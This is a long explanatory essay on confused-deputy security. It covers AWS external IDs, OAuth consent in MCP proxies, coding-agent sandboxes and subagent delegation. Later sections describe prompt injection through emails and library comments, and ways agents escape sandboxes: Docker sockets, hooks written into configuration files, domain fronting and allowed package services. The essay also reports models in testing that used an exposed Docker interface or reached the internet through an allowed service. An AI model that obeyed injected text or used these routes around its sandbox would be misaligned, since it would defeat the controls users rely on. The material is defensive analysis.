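If Example Corp gives each customer a different ID and doesn't let them change it, only the bakery's requests can match the bakery's role. If customers choose their own IDs, the second customer can enter 12345 too. AWS then receives the same ARN and ID whichever customer made the request.

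AWS tells customers to use an ID that only they and the company know and that others can't guess, but it also says that it doesn't treat the ID as a secret. Anyone with permission to view the role can see the ID. Secrecy isn't necessary if Example Corp handles the IDs correctly. The second customer may know that the bakery's ID is 12345, but it can't make Example Corp send that number, and it can't assume the role directly because the trust policy allows only Example Corp's account. Secrecy becomes important when a company lets customers edit their IDs, because it may then be the only thing protecting the role.

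The customer must also require the correct ID in its trust policy. If the bakery leaves this condition out, AWS accepts the request with any ID or none. AWS therefore advises companies like Example Corp to test each new role with and without the correct ID, and not to store the role's ARN if the role works without that ID.

NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes the ID as a way for the company to prove which customer it is acting for. "Prove" seems too strong, because AWS relies on the company to send the right ID. An attacker who took over Example Corp's systems could send the correct ID for every customer. The bakery's main protection would then be the permission policy, which limits what anyone can do with the role.

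### How often companies got it wrong

The security company Praetorian tested how 90 vendors handled external IDs and published the results in 2020 as *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*. Praetorian found that 37 per cent had not implemented the ID correctly. Some had not understood its purpose, while others protected it when a customer first connected an account but let the customer edit it later. A further 15 per cent locked the ID on their web page, but their servers still accepted a changed one.

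When the testers found that they could change an ID, they opened a second account with the vendor to see whether anything else would stop the attack. Many vendors did stop it by refusing to connect an AWS account that another customer had already connected. But this protection can lapse when a customer leaves. The vendor can't delete the role, because it belongs to the customer, and customers often forget to delete it. An attacker could then connect the former customer's AWS account.

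Vendors had a commercial reason to make the ID editable. A business with more than 50 AWS accounts may want to use the same ID for all of them because that is easier to set up. But someone who learned the ID from a less important account could use a vulnerable vendor to reach the most sensitive one. Praetorian recommends that vendors generate a long random ID, prevent customers from changing it, and, in case those steps fail, treat it like a private key.

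Praetorian's survey wasn't a random sample. The company found many of the vendors while working for its clients, and most of them sold cloud security. The survey left out vendors that connected to customers' accounts only with keys. Praetorian also contacted the vulnerable vendors about the flaw, so the figures are weak evidence about those companies today.

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the accounts of thousands of organisations that use Datadog's monitoring products. Organisations had an average of 10.2 roles for outside vendors, with a median of 3. Two per cent of these roles didn't require an external ID. That is roughly one unprotected role for every five organisations, although the unprotected roles are probably spread unevenly.

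The two per cent can't be compared with Praetorian's figures because Datadog checked whether the customer's role required an ID, while Praetorian checked whether the vendor let customers change it. A role can require the ID 12345 and pass Datadog's check even though the vendor lets anyone enter 12345, so the lower figure doesn't show that vendors have fixed their websites.

Datadog also found that 10 per cent of vendor integrations had dangerously broad permissions, which let the vendor read all the data in the account or take over the account. An external ID doesn't address this problem. The bakery could require the right ID and still give Example Corp far more access than it needs to monitor spending.

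### Giving the company a key

With an external ID, the customer supplies a name that anyone could supply, and the company has to add the right ID. The customer could instead give the company a secret key to an identity in the customer's account. Without the key, the second customer couldn't connect the bakery's account just by knowing its name. The key works like a capability, since it identifies the account and grants access to it.

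Praetorian said that, when it did its survey, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services always based such access on a key supplied by the customer. It saw no clear reason to prefer AWS's approach in every case. AWS's main argument was that the vendor doesn't have to store keys, and that the temporary credentials expire after an hour. Praetorian replied that a vendor can keep renewing the credentials, so a role and its ID may work much like a key.

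Keys also have serious drawbacks. A thief can use a stolen key without going through the vendor, and customers often leave keys in place for years. In Datadog's 2024 data, 60 per cent of AWS users set up for key-based access had an active key more than a year old. Praetorian suggested combining keys and roles. The customer would give the vendor a key that can only be used to assume a role, and the role would accept requests only from the vendor's network. A thief would then need both the key and access to that network, but the vendor would again have to protect its customers' keys.

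### When one AWS service calls another

AWS's own services also act for many customers. CloudTrail, for example, records what happens in an account and can save its logs in a bucket, a storage area in Amazon's S3 service. The bucket can belong to a different account, so a business can keep all its logs in one place. The bucket's owner lets CloudTrail write there by adding a rule to the bucket's policy.

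However, CloudTrail works for every AWS customer, and if the rule has no conditions, it covers CloudTrail's work for all of them. A stranger can then set up CloudTrail in their own account and have it save their logs in someone else's bucket. They need only the bucket's name, just as the user at Tymshare needed only to name BILL as an output file.

To prevent this, AWS services include information about the customer in their requests to other services. The bucket's owner can then add one of four conditions:

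| Condition | CloudTrail must be acting for |
|---|---|
| aws:SourceArn | a particular resource, such as one CloudTrail log |
| aws:SourceAccount | a particular account |
| aws:SourceOrgPaths | a particular part of an organisation |
| aws:SourceOrgID | a particular organisation |

An organisation here is a group of accounts managed together. AWS introduced the last two conditions because long lists of individual accounts were hard to manage and could make a policy exceed its size limit. These conditions are broader, so they admit more callers. If a bucket accepts logs from the whole organisation, an intruder in any member account can have CloudTrail write to the bucket.

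These conditions avoid the mistake that Praetorian found, because AWS supplies the information and customers can't edit it. But the bucket's owner still has to add the condition, and many owners didn't. In 2021, researchers from the security company Wiz presented flaws of this kind in CloudTrail and two other services. According to Black Hat's summary of their talk, *Breaking the Isolation* (2021), an attacker could use the services to read and write certain files in other customers' private buckets.

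AWS corrected the policies and alerted the affected customers. Wiz's *Black Hat 2021* reports that five months later, more than 90 per cent of the surveyed buckets for the Serverless Repository service were still vulnerable. More than 25 per cent of the surveyed environments still had the faulty CloudTrail policy. Wiz warned that its sample might not represent AWS customers in general. Still, customers seem slow to change policies that work, even after AWS alerts them to a problem.

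AWS can fix some flaws without its customers' help. In 2022, researchers found that they could make AppSync, an AWS service for building application interfaces, assume roles in other customers' accounts if those roles trusted AppSync. The flaw was in how AppSync handled requests, so AWS could protect every customer by repairing the service. Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022) reports that AWS did so and confirmed that nobody had used the flaw against its customers.

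Large organisations can now set source conditions for all their accounts through resource control policies. AWS's example policy blocks AWS services from using the organisation's buckets on behalf of outsiders. But some services don't include the source account in their requests, and blocking those requests could break useful features. The example therefore applies only when the source account is present, which leaves other requests to each bucket's own policy.

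Few organisations use this central method, although the share rose from 0.1 per cent in 2025 to 0.4 per cent in 2026, according to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026). Over the same period, the share with any "data perimeter", a rule that limits access to trusted accounts or networks, rose from 40 to 55 per cent. Datadog counted many conditions besides the source conditions, including restrictions on internet addresses, so this increase is only weak evidence that more customers have closed this gap.

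### One registered identity for many AI applications

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Docker's sandboxed agents use to reach outside tools, can create a similar problem with users' consent. Suppose a company has an online calendar that other programs can use through an API. A developer sets up an MCP proxy server for the calendar. Many AI applications send their requests to the proxy, which calls the API for them.

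The proxy asks for access to a user's calendar through OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program access to an online service without sharing their password. OAuth normally works as follows:

1. The program sends the user's browser to the service's authorization server, along with the program's client ID and a return address.
2. The authorization server asks the user whether to give the program access.
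3. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
4. The program exchanges the code for a token and presents the token with each later request.

A proxy goes through these steps twice. An AI application requests access from the proxy, and the proxy requests access from the calendar company. The proxy gives each application its own client ID, and new applications may be able to register automatically. But the proxy uses a single fixed client ID with the calendar company, so the company can't tell from that ID which application the request is for.

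Suppose a user approves access for a writing assistant. The calendar company's authorization server saves a cookie in the user's browser recording that the user approved the proxy's client ID. Later, a malicious application registers with the proxy, and its maker persuades the user to click a link that starts a new access request. The authorization server recognises the proxy's ID, finds the cookie and skips the approval prompt. The proxy then sends its own code to the malicious application's return address, and the application can exchange the code for a token and use the calendar as that user.

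The user consented to access by

(writing assistant, calendar)

but the calendar company recorded only

(proxy, calendar)

A request for the malicious application matches the same record. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the attack requires a fixed client ID, automatic registration, a cookie that remembers consent, and a proxy that doesn't ask for consent separately for each application. PKCE, OAuth's protection against stolen codes, doesn't stop this attack. With PKCE, the program that starts a request creates a secret and needs it to exchange the code. The malicious application started the request, so it has the secret.

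### Recording consent for each application

The proxy must therefore keep its own record of which applications each user has approved, and check it before sending the user to the calendar company. The calendar company can't easily do this because it knows only the proxy. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), part of the current specification, requires proxies to get separate consent if they have a fixed client ID and let applications register automatically.

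The proxy's consent page must show the application's name, the access it requests and the address that will receive the code. The address matters because a malicious application could use a familiar name. The proxy must also check that this address exactly matches the registered one. If the proxy records consent in a cookie, the cookie must identify the particular application, because recording only that the user has consented would recreate the original problem inside the proxy.

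Before sending the browser to the calendar company, the proxy saves a random value that it will check when the browser returns. It must wait until the user has approved the application on its consent page before saving this value. Otherwise, an attacker could send the user straight to the calendar company with a prepared link, and the proxy would accept the result without that approval.

The July 2026 revision of the specification discourages automatic registration of this kind. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says Client ID Metadata Documents replace it. An application's ID is now the web address of a document that describes it, and the authorization server reads that document instead of keeping a registration. The attack still works on proxies that support the older method. A proxy that accepts unfamiliar applications through the new method also seems to need separate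 consent for each one, because it may still have only one client ID with the calendar company.

The new method also has weaknesses. Applications on a user's computer often use a return address that points back to that computer, and according to the Model Context Protocol specification, the documents alone can't stop one program there from impersonating another. An authorization server also now has to fetch a web address supplied by an application it doesn't know. A malicious application could supply the address of a private administration page that the server can reach but the application can't. The server would then be a confused deputy, so the Model Context Protocol guidance recommends blocking requests to private addresses.

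### Why servers must not pass on tokens

After the user approves the writing assistant, the assistant sends a token to the proxy with each request. The specification forbids token passthrough, the simplest design, in which the proxy passes this token on to the calendar API.

If the proxy passed on the user's token, the calendar company would apply the user's own rights, and the proxy wouldn't add any. But the token would have to work at both the proxy and the calendar. If users also presented it to a recipe service, that service, or anyone who took it over, could use the tokens to read their calendars.

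To prevent this, a token should have an audience, which is the service that may accept it. An AI application must say which MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for anyone else. The proxy then needs a separate token for the calendar API. If A(t) is the audience of token t, the two tokens have

A(t₁) = {proxy} and A(t₂) = {calendar API}

The calendar API would reject t₁, and the proxy would reject t₂. (Some tokens can also record a whole chain of delegation.)

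Passthrough may also leave a token unchecked, because the calendar company and the proxy may each rely on the other to check it. The calendar's logs may show the wrong program as the source of a request, which makes an attack harder to investigate. And if the proxy can't read a token issued by the calendar company, it may not be able to identify the calling application or limit how many requests that application makes.

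With separate tokens, the proxy holds calendar tokens for many users and must choose the right one for each request. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes a similar problem with identifiers for unfinished work, such as a shopping cart. If an attacker obtains the identifier of someone else's cart, a server that doesn't check ownership may let them change its contents. Like an ARN, the identifier specifies a resource without showing that the caller is entitled to use it. The server should therefore store each identifier with its owner's user ID and compare that with the user ID from the caller's verified token.

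Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, says the July revision turned lessons from confused-deputy failures and misused tokens into requirements. Some of these requirements predate the revision. WorkOS says that applications have had to specify a token's audience since June 2025, but that many developers still omit it and many servers don't check it. The protection also depends on an authorization server that can issue tokens for a particular audience, and MCP doesn't require servers to use authorization.

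### Who has to know the customer

External IDs and separate consent both connect a request to the party the deputy is acting for. The deputy has to identify that party correctly, because the services it calls can't. AWS can't see which customer is logged in to Example Corp's website, and the calendar company can't see which application is using the proxy.

| Repair | Who identifies the customer or application | Who checks | How it can fail |
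|---|---|---|---|
| External ID | the vendor | AWS | the vendor lets customers change the ID, or the role doesn't require one |
| Source condition | the AWS service | AWS | the resource's owner leaves out the condition |
| Consent for each application | the proxy | the proxy | the proxy records consent too broadly, or the user approves the wrong application |

The main difference is who makes the check. Example Corp sends the external ID to AWS, which compares it with the bakery's policy. If Example Corp mistakenly tries to use the bakery's role for another customer but sends that customer's ID, AWS catches the mistake. An MCP proxy makes the check itself. The calendar company sees the same client ID for every application, so it can't catch the mistake if the proxy skips the check.

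A token's audience prevents a token issued for the proxy from working at the calendar API, but it doesn't show whether the user approved the application presenting the token. The proxy therefore also needs to check for that approval.

Even with both in place, the proxy can verify only that the user approved the application and that the application may use the calendar. If the writing assistant reads an email containing hidden instructions and sends the proxy a request to delete tomorrow's meetings, the request will pass all these checks.

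## Coding agents whose shell is sandboxed and whose helpers are not

A coding agent can read hidden instructions, like those in the writing assistant's email, in places such as a web page or a software library. If the AI model behind the agent follows them, this is called prompt injection. For example, a comment in a library could lead the agent to look for passwords and send them to an attacker. A sandbox can limit the agent's commands, but the agent also works through tool servers, editors and network services, many of which run outside the sandbox.

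### What Claude Code's sandbox covers

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on the user's machine. It passes the user's instructions to an AI model, Claude, and the model replies with tool calls, which are structured requests that Claude Code carries out. One tool runs shell commands, the typed commands programmers use to build and test software. Other tools read files, edit them or fetch web pages.

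According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system restricts the shell commands the model requests and all the processes they start. These commands can write to the project directory and a temporary directory, and they can reach only the internet hosts the user allows. They can still read most of the computer, including files that contain keys, unless the user blocks those files. On Linux, Claude Code builds the sandbox with Bubblewrap, as Flatpak does. On macOS, it uses the built-in Seatbelt.

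| Part | Inside the sandbox? | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and their child processes | yes | the operating system's sandbox rules |
| Claude Code's own file and web tools | no | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Local MCP servers | no | the user's own rights |
| Hooks | no | the user's own rights |
| The user's code editor | no | the user's own rights |
| The network proxy | no | its list of allowed hosts |

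Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain moments, such as after an edit. Claude Code starts hooks and local MCP servers as its own child processes, so they don't inherit the restrictions placed on sandboxed commands. The user normally starts the editor, so the sandbox doesn't apply to it either.

Suppose a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder of tax records. A shell command then can't open the folder, but the setting doesn't apply to Claude Code's file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. An MCP server with a file-search tool could also read the folder. Permission rules can stop the model from calling that tool, but they don't restrict what the server does after it accepts a call.

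A sandboxed command can't call these tools itself, but it can print text that the model reads and may respond to with a tool call. A malicious test program could print an instruction to open the tax records. If the model followed it, the file-reading tool would open the records, which the program couldn't do.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. When a command fails because of a restriction, the model may ask to run it again without the sandbox. Depending on the user's settings, the user or a second AI model reviews the request, or nobody does. If the user has already written a rule that allows the command, that rule approves the second attempt too.

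Users can also exempt particular commands from the sandbox. The "docker" command doesn't work there, so Anthropic suggests exempting the Docker commands a project needs. One of these, "docker compose", takes its instructions from a file that is usually in the project directory. Anthropic warns that the model can edit such a file and then run the command outside the sandbox. The exempted command then acts as a deputy, carrying out the instructions of whoever last edited the file.

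Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced the sandbox, reported that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. That figure measures convenience, and the announcement gave no comparable figure for attacks. It also described even a successful prompt injection as "fully isolated", whereas the current documentation says that the sandbox reduces risk but isn't a complete boundary. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work.

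Cloudflare draws the boundary differently for agents on its platform. Its *Sandbox* describes a container in its own virtual machine, attached to an agent that runs elsewhere. Commands in the container can't read the agent's storage or environment variables, and they can reach the internet only if the developer allows it. In Cloudflare's example, the developer hides the agent's ordinary file tools from the model and gives it a single tool, which runs commands in the container. The model therefore can't use a file tool to get around the limits on the shell. But any other tool the developer adds would run with the agent's rights and could become another deputy.

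Cloudflare's design suits an agent that works on a server with its own copy of a project. Claude Code's shell sandbox lets an agent work directly on the user's files with the programs already installed on the user's machine, which is convenient but lets the agent reach many more services.

### Sockets, local servers and other applications

Claude Code has a setting that lets sandboxed commands connect to particular Unix sockets. Anthropic warns that this can expose powerful system services, and that allowing access to the Docker socket, for example, effectively grants access to the whole host. In 2024, an OpenAI model under test used an exposed Docker interface on the machine that hosted its evaluation.

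The protection differs between operating systems:

| Route out of the sandbox | macOS | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Unix sockets | Seatbelt blocks them by default | an optional seccomp filter blocks them |
| Servers on the user's own machine | one setting opens all of them | no direct connection |
| Control of other applications | Apple Events, which the sandbox blocks by default | D-Bus, which uses a Unix socket |

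On Linux, the sandbox can run without the seccomp filter, but then it doesn't block Unix sockets. Seccomp can examine the numbers passed to a system call but can't read a socket's path from the program's memory, so the filter can't distinguish the Docker socket from the display server's. Claude Code also has a setting that opens every Unix socket to sandboxed commands. Landlock's newer controls could distinguish sockets by path, but Anthropic's Linux setup instructions rely on Bubblewrap and seccomp.

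Windows Subsystem for Linux 2 (WSL2) runs Linux programs on a Windows computer. When a Linux command launches a Windows program, WSL2 sends a request over a Unix socket and Windows starts the program, so the program isn't a child of the Linux command and doesn't inherit its sandbox. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* stated that the sandbox blocked these launches. The October version adds that the sandbox blocks them only if the user has installed the seccomp filter.

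On macOS, applications can control one another with messages called Apple Events. A user may want to let sandboxed commands send them so that a command can open a login page. Anthropic says that allowing this removes the sandbox's protection against running code outside it, because a sandboxed command can then launch other applications outside the sandbox. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings files allow Apple Events, so a malicious project can't enable them just by including the setting.

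Programmers also run databases and test servers on their own machines, at a network address called localhost. A Mac user can let sandboxed commands connect to localhost, but this opens every port (a numbered connection point), so the commands can reach every service listening there. Anthropic's example is a debugger, a program that controls other programs while they run. If the debugger accepts requests without checking who sent them, a sandboxed command can use it to act outside the sandbox.

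On Linux, a sandboxed command has its own private localhost and can't connect directly to the user's servers, such as a database. The documented solution is to run the command outside the sandbox, where it can reach the database but also has no file or network limits. Neither system has a setting that opens a direct connection to the database alone.

### The egress proxy, step by step

Claude Code's sandbox gives commands no direct route to the internet. On Linux, they run in a separate network namespace with no connection to the user's network, and on macOS, Seatbelt blocks connections to anything except a proxy. This egress proxy runs outside the sandbox and carries its network traffic, so even ordinary internet access is a request to a deputy. Anthropic's 2025 announcement describes the link between the sandbox and the proxy as a Unix socket.

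Suppose a command needs to download a JavaScript library from the npm registry, a public collection of software packages:

1. Claude Code starts the command with environment variables that tell it to use the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org.
3. The proxy compares this name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so a new name needs a decision from the user or from whatever else the current mode provides.
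4. The proxy looks up the network address that belongs to the name, and refuses if the name leads only to local addresses.
5. It opens the connection and passes data in both directions. The data is usually encrypted, and by default the proxy doesn't decrypt it.

The protection holds even if a program ignores the environment variables, because that program then can't connect to any host, allowed or not. This also breaks some legitimate programs, including most database clients.

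The fourth step prevents a confused deputy. The proxy runs on the user's machine, so it can reach local services that the sandboxed command can't, and whoever controls a domain can point its name to a local address. On a rented cloud server, one such address belongs to a service that can provide the server's own credentials. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to allowed names without checking their addresses. Claude Code's proxy still skips this check when a company sends its traffic through a second proxy, because the second proxy looks up the address.

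### What a list of domains doesn't check

A user who allows github.com probably wants the agent to download code. The same entry also lets a command upload the user's private code to a stranger's GitHub account, because both requests go to the same domain. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains carries this risk. The list of allowed domains applies only to sandboxed commands, so Claude Code's web-fetching tool needs its own rules.

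The proxy can't verify the destination either. The command supplies the hostname, and the proxy doesn't decrypt the connection to check that the request inside is for the same site. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, and a technique called domain fronting uses the name of one such site to reach another. Anthropic acknowledges that code in the sandbox could use it to reach hosts that aren't on the list.

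A third gap remains even if every name is genuine. An allowed service may fetch something from another host or forward a request there. If L is the list of allowed hosts and F(h) is the set of hosts that the service at h will contact for its users, a sandboxed command can cause requests to

L ∪ F(h₁) ∪ F(h₂) ∪ …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the hosts in L. The user sees only L. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service that their sandbox allowed them to use. A package service looks like an unremarkable entry on such a list, since most software projects need one.

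One fix is to have the proxy read the requests. Claude Code lets users replace its proxy with their own, which can decrypt traffic and apply finer rules. But Claude Code's domain lists, prompts and local-address check don't apply to traffic through the replacement, so the replacement has to do all the filtering. Claude Code normally gives commands two proxies for different kinds of traffic. If the user replaces only one, a command can use whichever is more permissive.

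Cloudflare offers a programmable version for its sandboxes. One example in its *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) accepts only GET requests, the kind browsers use to read pages, and logs and refuses all others. A sandbox can also start with access to GitHub and npm, then lose it after installing its libraries, which would give an injected instruction less time to use those hosts. Limiting requests to GET is less effective against leaks, because a program can put private data in the URL it requests.

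### Keys that the agent can use but not read

Many tasks require a key to an online service. Programmers often store keys in environment variables, which child processes normally inherit, so any command the agent runs can print them or send them elsewhere. An attacker who obtains a key can use it from another computer long after the agent has stopped.

Credential injection keeps the key outside the sandbox, as Docker's proxy does for its agents. In Claude Code's version, called masking, the user specifies which variable holds the key and which hosts may receive it. Commands get a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to those hosts.

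The proxy has to decrypt a request to replace the placeholder with the real key, so the user has to turn on an experimental setting for decryption. If they forget, the service receives the placeholder and refuses the request, but the key isn't exposed. Requests to AWS contain a signature that a program calculates from the secret key and the request's contents, so the proxy also has to calculate a new signature with the real key. It can't do this for some requests, including streaming uploads.

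A command that can't read a key still has authority to use it through the proxy. Let A be the set of actions that the key permits, and let B be the set of requests to which the proxy will add it. The agent's authority from that key is

A ∩ B

If the proxy checks only that a request is going to GitHub's API, B contains every request to that API. If the key works only there, A ∩ B equals A, so an agent whose key can delete repositories can delete them. Injection limits where and when the agent can use the key, which is valuable, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the key while it has access.

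If the user doesn't specify hosts for a masked key, Claude Code's proxy inserts the key into requests to any allowed domain. A command could then make the proxy send a GitHub key to an unrelated company whose domain the user had allowed. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's own settings files, because a malicious project could otherwise choose where the user's keys go.

In Cloudflare's simplest example, the proxy adds a key to every request to a certain host. The sandboxed program doesn't have to present a placeholder or specify a key, so this is ambient authority. Claude Code's placeholders at least make a program indicate which key to use. However, a program can still be tricked into presenting a placeholder, just as it can with a real key.

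Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code shows how a proxy can limit what an agent can do through a service outside its sandbox. The agent works in a virtual machine with a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. When the agent uploads code with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software, the proxy checks that the upload goes to the branch chosen for the session before attaching the user's real GitHub token. The agent can therefore change only that branch, even if the token permits changes to others. It can still upload harmful code there, so someone needs to review the code before using it.

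Cloudflare's proxy can also choose a key based on which sandbox sent the request. A company that runs agents for many customers could use this to avoid Example Corp's mistake with the bakery. The platform identifies the sandbox, so a program inside can't get another customer's access by giving that customer's name.

### Files that helpers run later

A sandboxed command can act through a program outside the sandbox without using a socket, by writing a file that the program later reads and acts on. For example, the agent might add a hook to a settings file that Claude Code loads the next time it starts. Claude Code then runs the hook outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights, even if the command that wrote it has already finished.

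The AI Red Team at NVIDIA, a group that tests AI systems by attacking them, treats this as one of the main risks. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, published in January 2026, lists three mandatory controls:

- restrict network access to known destinations
- block the agent from writing files outside its project directory
- block it from changing configuration files anywhere, including in the project

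The third rule is necessary because many of these files are in the project directory, which the agent is allowed to edit. They can define hooks, commands that start MCP servers, and scripts for the agent's extensions. Agents often run these helpers outside the sandbox. The damage can also spread to other people if a programmer shares the altered file with the rest of the project through Git.

NVIDIA advises that the agent shouldn't be able to edit these files even with the user's approval, and that the user should make any changes by hand. A hook can look harmless in an approval prompt, and a user who has approved fifty prompts that day may not read the next one carefully. The advice still seems strict, since programmers often want an agent to help with configuration.

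Claude Code's shell sandbox follows much of this advice. Commands can't change its settings files, its hooks, the list of MCP servers or the settings directories of common editors, and the user can't exempt individual files from this rule. But these protections disappear if the user turns off the sandbox's file restrictions and keeps only its network restrictions. Anthropic warns that a command could then change a file and so widen its own access the next time it runs.

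NVIDIA also recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts, including hooks and MCP servers, and where possible running them as a separate user, because sandboxing only the shell leaves several unsandboxed ways to run code. Anthropic's sandbox runtime puts the entire Claude Code process inside a sandbox. MCP servers and hooks inherit its restrictions because they are child processes. A server that needs the user's email or a company database will work only if the sandbox allows that access, and the agent's shell commands may then be able to use it too.

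The runtime has trouble with configuration files for a different reason. The sandbox has to let Claude Code write to its own settings directory. Anthropic advises users to block the files from which Claude Code loads hooks, permission rules and server definitions. Otherwise, a sandboxed session can leave behind instructions that run without a sandbox at the next ordinary launch. On Linux, the runtime also lists the files to protect when it starts, so the list doesn't cover a project that the agent downloads later.

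NVIDIA and Anthropic disagree more clearly about remembering approvals. NVIDIA says that a user's approval of a dangerous action should never carry over to the next one, because an attacker may exploit it later. In Claude Code, approving a new host usually allows it for the rest of the session, and the user can make the approval permanent. Claude Code's auto mode is closer to NVIDIA's advice, because a second AI model reviews the hosts that each command requests, and its approval lasts only while that command runs. But this replaces a person's decision with a model's, and NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, describes AI reviewers as a weak defence on their own.

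The July guidance repeats that a sandbox must not be able to change its own configuration. It also recommends keeping long-lived keys away from the agent and using a broker, a separate service that issues short-lived tokens with few rights. The broker reduces set A and a proxy reduces set B, so it makes sense to use both.

### Strands Box and rules about earlier actions

In October 2026, AWS introduced Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that tries to put every service the agent uses behind one set of rules. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it is a preview version that so far runs only on Macs with Apple's own processors. Seatbelt confines the agent, and the agent's actions pass through four checkpoints:

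- an interpreter for shell commands
- an interpreter for programs in Python, a programming language
- a broker for MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic

Each checkpoint queries a policy engine, which denies any action that no rule permits. The rules are written in Dogwood, a language AWS released earlier in the year. The gateway also injects keys, much as Claude Code's proxy does.

All four checkpoints record actions in a shared history, so a rule can refer to what the agent has already done. For example, one rule can let the agent upload code only after its tests have passed, and another can block web requests after it has read a file of customer data. The second rule applies whether a shell command or a Python program read the file. An ordinary list of domains can't express that rule, because the same request may be acceptable before the agent reads the file and unacceptable afterwards.

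Like IPC inspection on Android, the customer-data rule also blocks harmless requests. In return, the agent can't evade the rule by disguising the data.

Another example limits an agent to $100 a day through a payment service. If the agent has already made payments p₁ to pₙ that day, the engine should allow a new payment p only if

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + p ≤ 100

A rule applied to each payment separately would let an agent spend any amount through small payments. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS also plans rules about what an agent must eventually do, such as deleting a temporary copy of data, and rules for several agents working together.

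The history omits some file accesses. A user can give the agent direct access to certain files, which is simpler because programs can open them normally. The operating system still controls which of these files the agent can reach, but the policy engine doesn't detect when the agent reads or writes them. If the customer data is among them, the agent can read it without triggering the rule against later web requests. To prevent this, the user has to leave the data off the direct list and make the agent go through the interpreters.

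Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who explained the design in a companion article, admits that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write. He says advanced coding agents already write them well, and AWS supplies instructions to help them. But a user who can't read the rules would have trouble noticing if an agent had given itself too much freedom.

Brooker also acknowledges that Strands Box requires users to trust more code than some alternatives do. That code includes complicated interpreters and software that intercepts network traffic. AWS wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors, and tested it extensively. But in Brooker's words, "more code means more opportunity for bugs", and a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. As with the flaw in Docker's authorization plugins, an interpreter might send one action to the policy engine for approval and then perform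 another.

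## Subagents that call external APIs

Strands Box checks what an agent does on the user's machine, but many useful actions happen on other companies' computers, such as when a bank makes a payment, a mail provider sends an email, or a shop issues a refund. An agent requests these actions through an API, the interface that an online service offers to other programs, and usually presents a token with each request. The agent that receives the user's task, called the orchestrator, can split the task into parts and start subagents to do them, so the request may come from a subagent rather than the agent the user spoke to.

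### The API is outside the sandbox

Suppose a finance subagent runs in a sandbox where it can't read the user's files and can connect only to the bank's API. The subagent sends the bank a request to pay a supplier. The sandbox allows the connection, and the bank's server checks the token sent with the request and moves the money.

Let T be the set of actions that the token permits at the bank. The subagent's authority over the account is

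- T, if the sandbox allows connections to the bank
- ∅, if it doesn't

Stricter file rules don't change T. As with requests to Docker, the kernel can't distinguish a request to read the balance from one to empty the account. A proxy that injects the token could refuse some requests, but only if someone has configured it with rules for this bank's API.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls sandboxing necessary but incomplete for this reason. A sandbox may stop a command that would erase the disk, but it can't determine whether the user's task justifies sending a particular email.

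Unlike a child process, which inherits restrictions, a subagent may inherit its parent's tools. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators and subagents, includes a prompt in which subagents get the parent's tools and workspace permissions unless a configuration file overrides them. A subagent given a small part of the task can therefore start with all the tools and permissions the orchestrator had for the whole task.

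The same prompt includes an instruction that the orchestrator should not give read-only subagents tasks that involve writing. This works only if the model follows it, whereas software can enforce a configuration file that leaves out the writing tools.

### How a summary turns into a payment

Surapani and colleagues describe how an orchestrator can lose a limit while delegating:

1. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
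2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains untrusted text.
3. The text asks for something else, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance subagent without the read-only limit.
5. A payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the request.
6. The service at the end verifies the caller but can't tell that an email led the orchestrator to exceed what the user had delegated.

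The read-only limit disappears at step 4. The prompt injection happens earlier, but it would have done much less harm if the orchestrator had given the subagent a token that could only read invoices. The payment at step 5 would then have failed, regardless of the email's contents.

The final service can check that the credential is genuine, which program it belongs to and whether it covers payments. It also receives the details of the request, such as the amount and the recipient. It doesn't receive the user's original instruction or the email. If a is the requested action, the service checks whether

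a ∈ {read invoices, make payments}

although the user delegated only

{read invoices}

Checking the user's rights wouldn't help, because the user is entitled to make payments from the account. Hardy's compiler was different because the user who named BILL had no right to write to it. In the invoice example, the person who lacks the right is the email's writer, and the service has no information that this person was involved.

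Surapani and colleagues list three differences between this case and a confused deputy in an operating system:

- The agent's decision depends on its prompt and on probability. A compiler normally does the same thing whenever it gets the same file name, so a programmer can reproduce a mistake and fix it. An agent may ignore the email in one test and obey it in the next.
- Authority comes through a chain of people, companies, software and subagents. At Tymshare, one operating system knew both the user's rights and the compiler's licence.
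- The attacker's request arrives as text inside a document, email or tool response. Hardy's user entered BILL in the place meant for a file name, whereas any sentence in any invoice could contain a request.

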